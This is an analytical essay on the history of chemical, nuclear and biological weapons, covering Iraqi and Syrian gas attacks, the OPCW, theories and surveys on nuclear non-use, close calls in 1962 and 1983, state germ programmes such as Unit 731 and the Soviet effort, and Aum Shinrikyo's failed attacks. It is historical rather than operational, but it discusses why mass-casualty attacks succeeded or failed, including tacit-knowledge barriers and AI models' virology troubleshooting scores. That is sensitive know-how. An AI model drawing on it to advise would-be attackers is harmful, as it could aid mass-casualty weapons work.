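Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s, mainly during its war with Iran, was the largest use of chemical weapons since the First World War, according to ACOUP's *Collections* (2020). Estimates of the death toll are poor. A table by Scientists for Global Responsibility gives about 20,000 deaths in Iran, with a question mark. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed up to 5,000 people. The government attacked civilians there to hold territory and crush a rebellion, so the violence was again instrumental.

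Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran in the 1980s. It then said that it supported the general rule against chemical weapons but had a right to defend itself. Price and Tannenwald contrast this with earlier arguments that gas was no worse than other weapons. In 1915 Germany openly defended gas as no crueller than artillery, and during the American debate over the Geneva Protocol a senator argued that it was more humane than bayonets and shrapnel.

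The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, went further than the Geneva Protocol. It bans making and possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and it created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members had to declare their stocks and destroy them under supervision. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared weapons, which were also the last of the stockpiles that members had declared by then. The treaty could not ban the production of chlorine, because water companies need it.

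Neither the norm nor the treaty stopped Syria from using gas. On 21 August 2013 government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, near Damascus. The usual estimate is about 1,400 dead, though some counts are as low as 400. Under threat of American military action, Syria joined the treaty and declared 26 sites, but it kept some of its weapons and went on using gas.

The OPCW's investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for attacks with sarin and chlorine in 2017. Their coordinator said that attacks of such a strategic nature would have required orders from the military command, according to The Times of Israel. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports a similar finding about Douma, and notes that an earlier inquiry had blamed the Islamic State for using mustard gas. The investigators' fifth report came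 out in January 2026. Its main conclusion, according to the statement *Syria* (2026) by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), was that a military helicopter probably dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people and affecting dozens more.

Writing soon after Ghouta, Price (2013) argued that the attack had reinforced the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and most governments were outraged. The argument has some merit, since people rarely deny doing what they think is acceptable. But if obeying a norm and breaking it both count as signs of its strength, no evidence could show that it was weak. A fairer test is whether the outrage changed what the Syrian government did. The government gave up much of its declared arsenal but kept using chlorine and returned to sarin. *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* (E-International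 Relations) adds that many of those responsible seemed unlikely to be prosecuted in the near term.

Inspectors gained much better access to Syria after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. They have reason to believe that about 100 sites existed beyond the 26 his government declared, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Two months later the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, which it had suspended in 2021.

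Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In early November they found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Assad's government had been a party to the treaty and admitted its inspectors for more than a decade while hiding part of its arsenal.

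## Nuclear weapons

Armies went back to poison gas several times after governments banned it, but no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki, and estimates of the dead by the end of that year run from about 110,000 to 210,000. The United States meant the bombings to force Japan's surrender, but President Harry Truman also had revenge in mind. In a letter of 11 August 1945, quoted by Preble (2017) in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, Truman said the bombs disturbed him, but so had Pearl Harbor and the murder of American prisoners.

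As of early December 2026, no state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In January 2026 these states had about 12,187 warheads, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all Russian or American.

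Other restraints have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that in August Pentagon officials previewed guidance that would give a larger role to limited strikes and to tactical weapons, which have lower yields and are meant for regional wars. But three months later Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to a1.ro's *Cine deține cele mai multe arme nucleare din lume în 2026* (2026).

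Eight countries have carried out a total of 2,055 nuclear tests, according to *Good news* (Lendon, 2026), and these often seriously harmed the health of people nearby. North Korea carried out the most recent test in September 2017, and by January 2026 the world had gone longer without one than at any time since 1945.

### Reactors without bombs

Nuclear fission also supplies about 9 per cent of the world's electricity. Around thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and only seven of them have nuclear weapons. The other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, have no power stations and made their bomb material in other reactors. The comparison exaggerates how many countries were close to a bomb, because ordinary power-station fuel cannot be used in one and most of these countries have no plant that could produce weapons material. But Japan, Germany, Canada and several others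 could have built weapons long ago and chose not to.

In the early 1960s many people expected nuclear weapons to spread further than they did. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 China and India had carried out nuclear tests and Israel had almost certainly built weapons, bringing the total to seven.

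Kennedy's forecast was conditional ("unless we are successful"), and governments then worked hard to prevent it from coming true. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspections. The United States promised to defend many of its allies, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. Sweden dropped its programme. South Africa secretly built six bombs and then dismantled them. The forecast failed partly because Kennedy assumed that countries able to build a bomb would want one, and partly because people who took the danger seriously acted on it. Nobody knows how much each reason contributed, so the small number of nuclear-armed states is only weak evidence that proliferation would have stayed rare without the effort to stop it.

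### Why no government has used one since 1945

Deterrence is the usual explanation for non-use, and it fits the Cold War well because American and Soviet leaders each expected a nuclear attack to bring one in return. It does not explain why the United States refrained between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the bomb. It also does not easily explain non-use in wars against opponents without nuclear weapons, such as the American war in Vietnam, the Soviet war in Afghanistan or Britain's war with Argentina over the Falklands.

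*The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, gives the best-known alternative. She argues that American leaders gradually came to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate, so that using them stopped being an ordinary military choice. Her evidence comes largely from records of what officials said in private. In 1953, for example, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to break down what he called a false distinction between atomic and other weapons. Because Dulles disliked the norm, his complaint is good evidence that he felt constrained by it.

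A more practical explanation is that nuclear weapons are rarely useful. Scientists advising the Pentagon during the Vietnam War concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would have little military benefit there and could invite attacks on American bases. Conventional weapons have also become far more accurate since then.

Physical and organisational controls address a different danger, that someone will fire a weapon without authority. From the 1960s the United States fitted many of its warheads with locks that open only with a code, and its crews must act in pairs. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from their launchers. These measures can stop a rogue officer or a thief, but not a president who gives a lawful order.

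The four explanations make different predictions, so evidence could in principle separate them.

| Explanation | Who should hold back | Who might still use a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | A leader whose enemy, or its ally, can retaliate | A leader whose enemy cannot retaliate |
| Taboo | A leader who would gain from a strike and has no retaliation to fear | A leader who does not share the norm |
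| Low usefulness | A leader whose conventional weapons will do the job | A leader with a target that only a nuclear weapon can destroy |
| Control | An officer without orders, or a thief | A leader with lawful authority |

The most informative cases are those in which a leader had something to gain from a nuclear strike and little retaliation to fear. Russia's war in Ukraine comes fairly close. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, believes that Putin considered using a nuclear weapon in late 2022. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, she thinks Russian officers objected because the military benefit was doubtful, and that Putin did not want to lose the respect of Xi Jinping and India's Narendra Modi, who had both spoken out against nuclear use. In her account, both low military usefulness and the norm against nuclear weapons discouraged a strike. Deterrence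 may also have played a part, because the American government had warned Russia of catastrophic consequences.

A similar case arose in 2026 during the American war with Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. Part of Iran's secretive Pickaxe Mountain site may lie 100 metres underground. Cook (2026), in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like*, notes that even the most powerful conventional American bombs would struggle to reach it. In early November the commentator Tucker Carlson claimed, without evidence, that a nuclear strike might be days away, though Trump had ruled one out in October. IBTimes UK's *White House Won't Rule Out Any Option* quotes him as saying, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to." The second sentence gives lack of need as a reason, which a person who felt a taboo would not have to add. But one remark in an interview is thin evidence of a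 president's reasons. Satellite images also suggested that the site could not yet enrich uranium, so destroying it with any weapon would have achieved little.

Even with good records, historians may not be able to fully separate the taboo's influence on leaders from practical calculation. If foreign governments would punish a nuclear attack because they think it wrong, a leader with no moral objection still has a practical reason to obey the taboo. Deterrence is probably the main reason that nuclear powers have not used nuclear weapons against one another. In wars against weaker opponents, the taboo and the weapons' limited military usefulness probably mattered more than deterrence.

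### What Americans would approve

Surveys have also tested the taboo. In *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013), several hundred Americans read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. The researchers varied how likely a conventional strike was to destroy the laboratory, but kept expected civilian deaths the same for conventional and nuclear strikes. When the two were equally likely to work, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. People who opposed a nuclear strike mostly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow. Press and colleagues concluded that the public's aversion to nuclear weapons was weak and depended mainly on the weapons' military usefulness.

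In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino recreated Truman's choice in a modern setting. Americans' approval of the atomic bombings had fallen from 85 per cent in August 1945 to 46 per cent in 2015, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017), but the polls had not asked people to choose between killing foreign civilians and losing American soldiers.

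The new survey polled a representative sample in July 2015. Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* gives the sample size as 620, based on an early account of the results. Respondents read a story in which Iran had attacked an American warship and started a war that had already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president could invade, losing about 20,000 more American lives, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing a city. Depending on their group, respondents read that the bombing would be a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, or a conventional strike that would kill 100,000.

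The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 67 per cent preferred the conventional attack to the invasion, and 55.6 per cent preferred the nuclear attack with the same death toll. The gap of about 11 points is the best measure of how much people objected to nuclear weapons as such, because the two attacks had the same purpose and death toll. Fewer than half preferred the nuclear strike that would kill 2 million. But about 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered it, almost the same share as for the smaller nuclear strike. In a 2017 talk at Harvard, Sagan called the difference between those two approval figures statistically insignificant (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

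In another version of the survey, Iran would surrender if Ayatollah Khamenei could stay on as a spiritual leader without political power. While 41.1 per cent of respondents chose this deal, 40.3 per cent still chose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people. Preble sees a desire for vengeance in this result. Some respondents may have thought that leaving Khamenei in place was dangerous, but others explained their support for the strike with remarks such as "Kill the cockroaches." Preble also cites a poll from November 1945 in which 22.7 per cent of Americans wished that Truman had quickly dropped many more bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender. Those bombings would have served no war aim. Ordinary people can evidently want destruction that gains them nothing when they are angry at an enemy, even if very few would carry it out themselves.

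Later surveys mostly point the same way. In 2019 Haworth, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a preventive attack on North Korea. Most opposed it, but about a third were in favour, and that share fell little when the attack was described as nuclear or far deadlier. Dill, Sagan and Valentino extended the experiments to Britain, France and Israel in 2022 and again found substantial support for nuclear strikes that offered a military advantage.

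These results are hard to explain by a taboo alone, because support rose as the military advantage grew. They also resemble American soldiers' answers about gas in 1944. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was unlikely to be "a serious constraint" on a president considering the use of nuclear weapons.

Defenders of the taboo reply that the surveys test the wrong people. Tannenwald's theory is mainly about leaders and officials, who know more about the consequences and would be responsible for them. A norm may also work by keeping nuclear options from reaching a president, whereas the survey presents one and guarantees that it will succeed. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and lack real political stakes. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, published in *International Organization*, calls the survey evidence impressive but argues that weaknesses in the underlying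 theory limit what it can explain about non-use.

Public attitudes also seem easy to change. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, the Stanford centre where Sagan works, notes that Americans' answers shift with the arguments they encounter in press reports. In other surveys, the same Western publics say they want to abolish nuclear weapons. Foreign opinion may matter as well. Schwartz (2024) quotes an American policy paper from 1950 that predicted Americans would rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union but Western Europeans would have more doubts.

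If the replies are right, leaders feel a taboo against using nuclear weapons, but the public would not enforce it. Non-use then depends on a small number of people in each nuclear-armed state, and a leader who felt no taboo could probably find popular support for a strike.

### Two close calls

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and the heat on board was severe. Vadim Orlov, who served on it, later said that the captain believed war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In his account, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped talk the captain down. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain gave such an order.

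On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected off clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

Neither incident was certain to lead to nuclear war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. If B-59 had fired its torpedo at a destroyer, the two sides might have been frightened into a truce. But deterrence did not remove these dangers, because it depends on people knowing what is happening, and the men on B-59 did not know. Fear of a surprise attack also makes a false warning more dangerous, since it gives leaders a reason to fire before they are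 sure the warning is real.

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban crisis, later said of the outcome, "We lucked out" (quoted in *Scrap nukes before our luck runs out*, The Korea Times, 2026). The absence of nuclear use since 1945 is compatible with that view, because even a 1 per cent risk each year would leave about a 44 per cent chance of none in 81 years. More optimistic observers reply that people caught the errors every time, which suggests that the safeguards worked. That is partly true of 1983, when Petrov was there to question the computer. In 1962, if Orlov was right, the outcome depended on which submarine Arkhipov had boarded.

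### Attacks on the nuclear industry

Non-state actors have attacked the nuclear industry many times without causing a nuclear disaster. In *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry*, De Cauwer, Barten and colleagues (2023) searched the Global Terrorism Database, a collection of attacks reported in the media, for incidents from 1970 to 2020. They found 91 in 25 countries. The attacks killed 19 people and injured 117, but none released radiation.

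Most of the attackers were not trying to cause a disaster. Opponents of nuclear power carried out more attacks than any other group, usually against installations and building sites, and they had no reason to want contamination. Separatists and jihadists killed the most people. Only 13 of the 91 incidents targeted working power reactors, while 15 involved fires or damage to cables and pylons, and 12 were attacks on scientists or engineers. The incident with the most injuries was a violent protest in South Korea in 2003 against a planned waste dump. One man in Japan carried out seven of the incidents in 2015, targeting a railway company because he thought it used too much electricity.

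The count leaves out some of the most worrying cases, because the database excludes attacks by states, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and plots that never became attacks. Members of the jihadist network behind the 2015 Paris attacks, for example, secretly watched a senior director of a nuclear research site in Mol, Belgium. De Cauwer and colleagues say it is still unclear whether they wanted radioactive material or planned to bomb the site.

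The database records no incident involving an insider, someone whose job gives lawful access to dangerous materials, machines or knowledge. But police investigating sabotage at a Belgian nuclear power station in 2014 discovered that a former contractor who had had access to its vital area had left in 2012 to fight in Syria. He was no longer there when the sabotage took place, but his case showed that a violent extremist could pass the security checks.

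No non-state group has built a nuclear bomb, mainly because none has obtained enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large industrial plants that are expensive and hard to hide, so a group would have to steal or buy the material. The amounts police have seized from smugglers have mostly been far too small for a weapon. Governments that own such material have strong reasons to guard it. A government that gave a bomb to terrorists would lose control over the target and risk retaliation if investigators traced the material to its source.

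Weapons experts disagree about how hard the remaining work would be for a group that had the material. At the least, it would need skilled people who could work together for a long time without being caught. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both looked for nuclear material, so lack of interest doesn't fully explain why no group has built a bomb. In the risk formula, the chance of success was the small factor, and it stayed small because the material was scarce. Bostrom's imagined home-made bomb is frightening because it needs no scarce material. Better instructions alone would not remove the need for material that only governments have produced.

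## State germ-weapon programmes

Germ weapons need no scarce material like plutonium, because any outbreak can supply the germs. In June 1763 Native American warriors were besieging Fort Pitt, a British post in western Pennsylvania, and smallpox had broken out inside. When two Delaware envoys came to urge the British to leave, the garrison refused and sent them home with two blankets and a handkerchief from the smallpox hospital. "I hope it will have the desired effect," wrote William Trent, a trader at the fort. The historian Elizabeth Fenn notes that the army later approved a bill for replacing the items. About two weeks after the gift, General Jeffery Amherst, the British commander in North America, wrote from New York with his own plan to spread smallpox, apparently unaware that his men had already tried it. Because Amherst and the garrison had the same idea during a single outbreak,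 Fenn suspects that such attempts were more common than the surviving documents show.

Nobody knows whether the blankets killed anyone, though smallpox did kill many people around the fort. A man who escaped from captivity in April 1764 reported that 30 or 40 Mingoes, as many Delawares and some Shawnees had died of it. But he dated the outbreak to the previous spring, before the envoys received the blankets in late June. Another captive traced the disease to a raid on settlers who were already sick. Kiger (2018), in *Did Colonists Give Infected Blankets to Native Americans as Biological Warfare?*, quotes the historian Philip Ranlet, who thinks the scheme failed. Ranlet argues that the infection on the blankets was too old, that most people who could catch smallpox had already had it, and that Trent would have boasted of a success. The last point is weak, since a trader in a besieged fort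 might never have learned what happened in the envoys' villages.

### Unit 731

Japan's army repeatedly used germs on civilians. Its programme was largely the work of an army doctor, Ishii Shiro, who by some accounts became convinced that Japan needed germ weapons when the Geneva Protocol banned their use in 1925. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005) describes how Ishii's staff began experimenting on prisoners in occupied north-eastern China in 1933. The army formally established Unit 731 in 1936, and it became the centre of a network that employed 10,045 people by the end of 1939. Many of its researchers came from leading Japanese universities.

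Surviving records document about 850 deaths in the experiments up to July 1943. Specialists widely accept a figure of 3,000 deaths at the unit's main site by the end of the war.

In October 1940 Japanese aircraft spread plague in the city of Ningbo, and Chinese researchers later identified 106 people who died. Tsuneishi calls this a military failure, given the risk to the bombers. Later attacks on cities did less damage because Chinese officials had learned to respond quickly. Ishii admitted to a superior in 1941 that starting an epidemic on purpose was "not as easy as some people think". The next year the army used germs, mainly cholera, on a much larger scale in Zhejiang province, and Japanese troops then entered the contaminated area. A captured Japanese medic said that more than 10,000 of them fell ill and more than 1,700 died. The army's general staff lost confidence in germ weapons.

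Estimates of Chinese deaths differ enormously. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses records in which attacks on towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, but one attack led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, has published claims totalling about 480,000 deaths across four regions, most of them from cholera. War and famine also spread cholera, and the Japanese authorities destroyed many of the unit's records, so it is very hard to say how many of these deaths the attacks caused. Most of the attacks seem to have done limited harm, but a few may have killed thousands.

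The attacks were instrumental violence, since Japan was testing weapons it hoped would help it win the war. American officials later gave Ishii's scientists immunity from prosecution in exchange for their findings.

### The American and Soviet programmes

The United States began its own programme in the early 1940s because its intelligence agencies believed that Germany had one. In 1942 President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill announced that they would use germ weapons only in retaliation, according to *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*. The American programme continued after the war and carried out large field trials. China and North Korea accused the United States of using germs in the Korean War, but Soviet documents that surfaced in 1998 indicate that the evidence was faked.

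President Richard Nixon ended the US offensive programme in November 1969, even though secret trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a large scale, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The paper suggests that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that the weapons were useless, so that they would not acquire a cheap counter to the American nuclear arsenal. Nixon was also facing heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam.

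His decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1972 and which came into force in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins for hostile purposes, but they may keep them for medical and protective work, and the treaty created no inspectorate to check that they comply.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own programme in secret, hiding much of the work inside a supposedly civilian organisation. Ken Alibek, a senior official there who moved to the United States in 1992, put the total staff at about 60,000 and described anthrax stocks of hundreds of tonnes. As far as is known, the Soviet Union never used these weapons in war. Alibek suspected that the Red Army had spread the disease tularaemia at Stalingrad in 1942, but later researchers concluded that the outbreak was probably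 natural.

| Programme | Years | Staff | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1931–1945 | About 10,000 in 1939 | About 3,000 prisoners, 1,700 or more Japanese soldiers and a disputed number of Chinese civilians |
| United States | 1942–1969 | About 3,900 during the Second World War | Three workers, from laboratory infections |
| Soviet Union | 1920s–1992 | About 60,000 in the 1980s | At least 66 people, in an accident in 1979 |

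Carus (2017), in *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, counts 23 countries that had, probably had or possibly had a programme. Most of these programmes were small, and only the American and Soviet ones could have caused casualties on the scale of nuclear weapons.

### Why skilled staff produced so little

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studies weapons programmes at George Mason University. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that some programmes achieved much less than their budgets would suggest because gathering the right information and experts is not enough. Germs are alive, and they change or die when people handle them badly. Working with them takes tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing.

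She developed the argument in a 2014 book, which Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) reviewed and debated with her in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. One of her examples is a bird-flu experiment. The plan to publish it caused alarm because terrorists might copy the work. The team had spent ten years preparing the experiment and four years carrying it out, but the published article was eight pages long and left out most of what they had learned.

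People learn these skills mainly from one another, so a programme's managers can help them spread or let them go to waste. The American programme had no unified management, went through several reorganisations and was usually a low priority. Soviet scientists had far more money, but they worked under rigid plans and constant political interference, and some faked results. Good work at one institute often failed to reach the others. The Soviet programme started 20 years before the American one, but by the 1960s the two had achieved about the same amount.

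The smaller programmes did worse. Iraq replaced many of its professional scientists with party loyalists. South Africa's government did not interfere with its scientists, but the director used the programme's resources to enrich himself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds similar failings in the germ work of Aum Shinrikyo.

Secrecy made all of this harder, because a hidden programme has to choose people for their loyalty and limit their contact with colleagues, both of which are bad for science. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the Biological Weapons Convention therefore did some good even without inspectors, since working underground damaged the programmes. The argument is a reply to critics who complain that the treaty merely drove programmes underground.

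The main objection is that new methods reduce the need for such skill. Lynn Eden, who introduced the 2016 debate, pointed out that CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA, had made genetic work much faster and more precise just as the book was nearly finished. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers in the book that scientists still depend on skills that teams build up over years. She cites the Soviet Union's last two decades of work, which produced no finished weapon based on genetically engineered germs. But another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, thought the Soviet programme was so badly run that its failure was a poor test of what genetic engineering could do. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that Soviet scientists did develop germs that were more virulent or harder to treat. The two accounts are compatible if those germs never became finished weapons, but they suggest that the programme's science was more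 advanced than its management.

A more recent version of the objection questions the idea of tacit knowledge itself. In 2025 an OpenAI model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test meant to measure hands-on knowledge. Jasper Götting, whose team built the test, told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit only because nobody can remember so many scattered facts without years of experience. If he is right, some of what the old programmes struggled to pass on could have been written down. Knowing how to fix a failed experiment is still different from having the manual skill to do it, or from being able to run a large organisation in secret.

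Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's comparison is strong evidence that germs, equipment and published papers were not enough to produce weapons in the twentieth century. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because none of the programmes she studied had today's tools.

### Why the weapons mostly went unused

Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used, or may have used, germ weapons. The programmes they list ran for roughly 280 years combined, or about one case for every 15 years of a programme. Many of the cases happened during the world wars, so the peacetime rate was lower.

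Commanders had practical reasons to doubt these weapons. A soldier infected with smallpox can keep fighting for about twelve days before he feels ill, and an officer planning an attack usually needs results sooner. Wind and weather affect where germs go. Germs can also infect the side that releases them, as happened to the Japanese army in Zhejiang. After almost three decades, the American programme had not produced a weapon that suited the armed forces' way of fighting.

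Deterrence also helped discourage states from using germ weapons. The Allies' policy in the Second World War was to use germs only in retaliation, and after 1945 the United States could threaten a nuclear response to a germ attack. Japan used germs mainly against China, which could not reply in kind, much as Italy had used gas in Ethiopia. But deterrence does not explain why the Soviet Union built so many germ weapons in secret, since they could not deter enemies who did not know about them.

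These restraints applied mainly to large attacks in war, since an assassin targeting one person has little reason to worry about the wind or about starting an epidemic. South Africa's programme developed poisons for assassination, and death squads linked to the apartheid government used them extensively.

In the debate that Eden and colleagues published, the political scientist Jacques Hymans argued that a weapon for mass killing may be easier to make than one for the battlefield, because it does not need precise targeting, quick and predictable effects or protection for friendly troops. If so, the armed forces' doubts are little guide to what would restrain someone who wanted only to destroy. Such a person would not care where the disease went next, and might welcome its spread.

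### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible, and a team of American and Russian scientists later showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

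Hymans argued that the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. He thought this undermined the idea that the Soviet programme had failed, because it had nearly caused a catastrophe long before it produced a weapon that satisfied the army. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident and that the anthrax was still under development. She considers a germ a weapon only when its makers can deliver it in a way that causes mass casualties.

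They disagree about what to count. Her definition is reasonable for judging whether a programme met its goals, but Hymans is right that it is a poor guide to the danger. The germ that killed people in Sverdlovsk did not yet qualify as a weapon under her definition. The risk formula would also leave out these deaths, because nobody had attempted an attack.

### What other governments knew

Germany had no significant germ-weapon programme in the Second World War, although American intelligence believed it did. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *United States Biological Overview* adds that the United States learned only after the war that Japan had one.

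The Soviet programme's size made it harder to hide completely. In the 1980s the American Defense Intelligence Agency published a report on it, with a chapter on Sverdlovsk, and judged that the work went far beyond what protection against disease could justify. But some prominent Western scientists found the story about contaminated meat plausible, and without inspections nobody could settle the question. Western governments began to understand the programme's full scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

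The Soviet Union made no known germ attacks in war during these years, while tens of thousands of people worked on its germ weapons. An accurate count of its attacks would therefore not have shown what the country was able or preparing to do.

Some outside accounts also exaggerated, crediting the Soviet Union with germ-filled warheads for its SS-18 long-range missile. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of a book by the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports their finding that no such system was ever completed or tested. After about 900 pages, the two historians could not say for certain why the Soviet Union had wanted germ weapons or whom it had planned to use them against.

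## Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted a catastrophe. Its aims are much clearer than the Soviet Union's because its leader preached about them and his senior followers later talked to researchers. The sect also had money, scientists and several years to work, so its history is the best available evidence of what happens when a non-state group seriously tries to kill on a huge scale.

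### A sect that wanted the apocalypse

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that in 1985 Asahara taught that an apocalypse was coming and that he and his followers could help avert it. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only his followers would survive, and finally he decided that Aum should bring it about. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, he hoped to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and to emerge from the wreckage as a new Christ. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* explains that he justified killing as a virtue by teaching that death could elevate a person's spirit.

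At its peak Aum had more than 10,000 followers in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere, according to iNFOnews' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. The Los Angeles Times (2001) put Aum's reported assets at more than $1 billion.

The violence began on a small scale. In late 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. A few months later members killed the dead man's best friend, who had become disillusioned and wanted to leave. They then murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the crimes, while ordinary members often helped without knowing what they were helping with. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier. Each crime also made leaving harder, because everyone in the inner circle was by then guilty of something.

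In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars running candidates for the Japanese parliament and won hardly any votes. This humiliation seems to have prompted Asahara to try to start the apocalypse he had been waiting for. Some of Aum's plans were far-fetched. Members searched the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla for an earthquake machine, and they talked about putting enormous mirrors into space. They also bought land in Australia, where they hoped to find uranium for a bomb. Their work on chemical and germ weapons had a sounder scientific basis.

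### The germ attacks

In 1990 Aum tried to make botulinum toxin, one of the most potent poisons known. Members sprayed the resulting liquid from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but he showed no signs of poisoning.

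That autumn the police arrested three Aum leaders for fraud in a land purchase, unaware that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum's leaders expected a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities. They revived the germ programme in 1992, this time focusing on anthrax. In 1993 they released a foul-smelling liquid from the roof of one of their buildings in a residential neighbourhood. Residents complained and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The bacteria belonged to a strain used in vaccines, and several members who had accidentally inhaled the material stayed healthy.

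Asahara concluded from these failures that the Americans had deliberately exaggerated the power of germ weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give a better explanation in *Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study, and from 2008 the Japanese authorities let his team interview senior Aum members in prison. The team found that Seiichi Endo, who ran the germ work, had trained as a virologist and had little experience with bacteria. Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). This is the tacit knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found important in state programmes. A government could have hired a bacteriologist, but Asahara relied on a few people he trusted.

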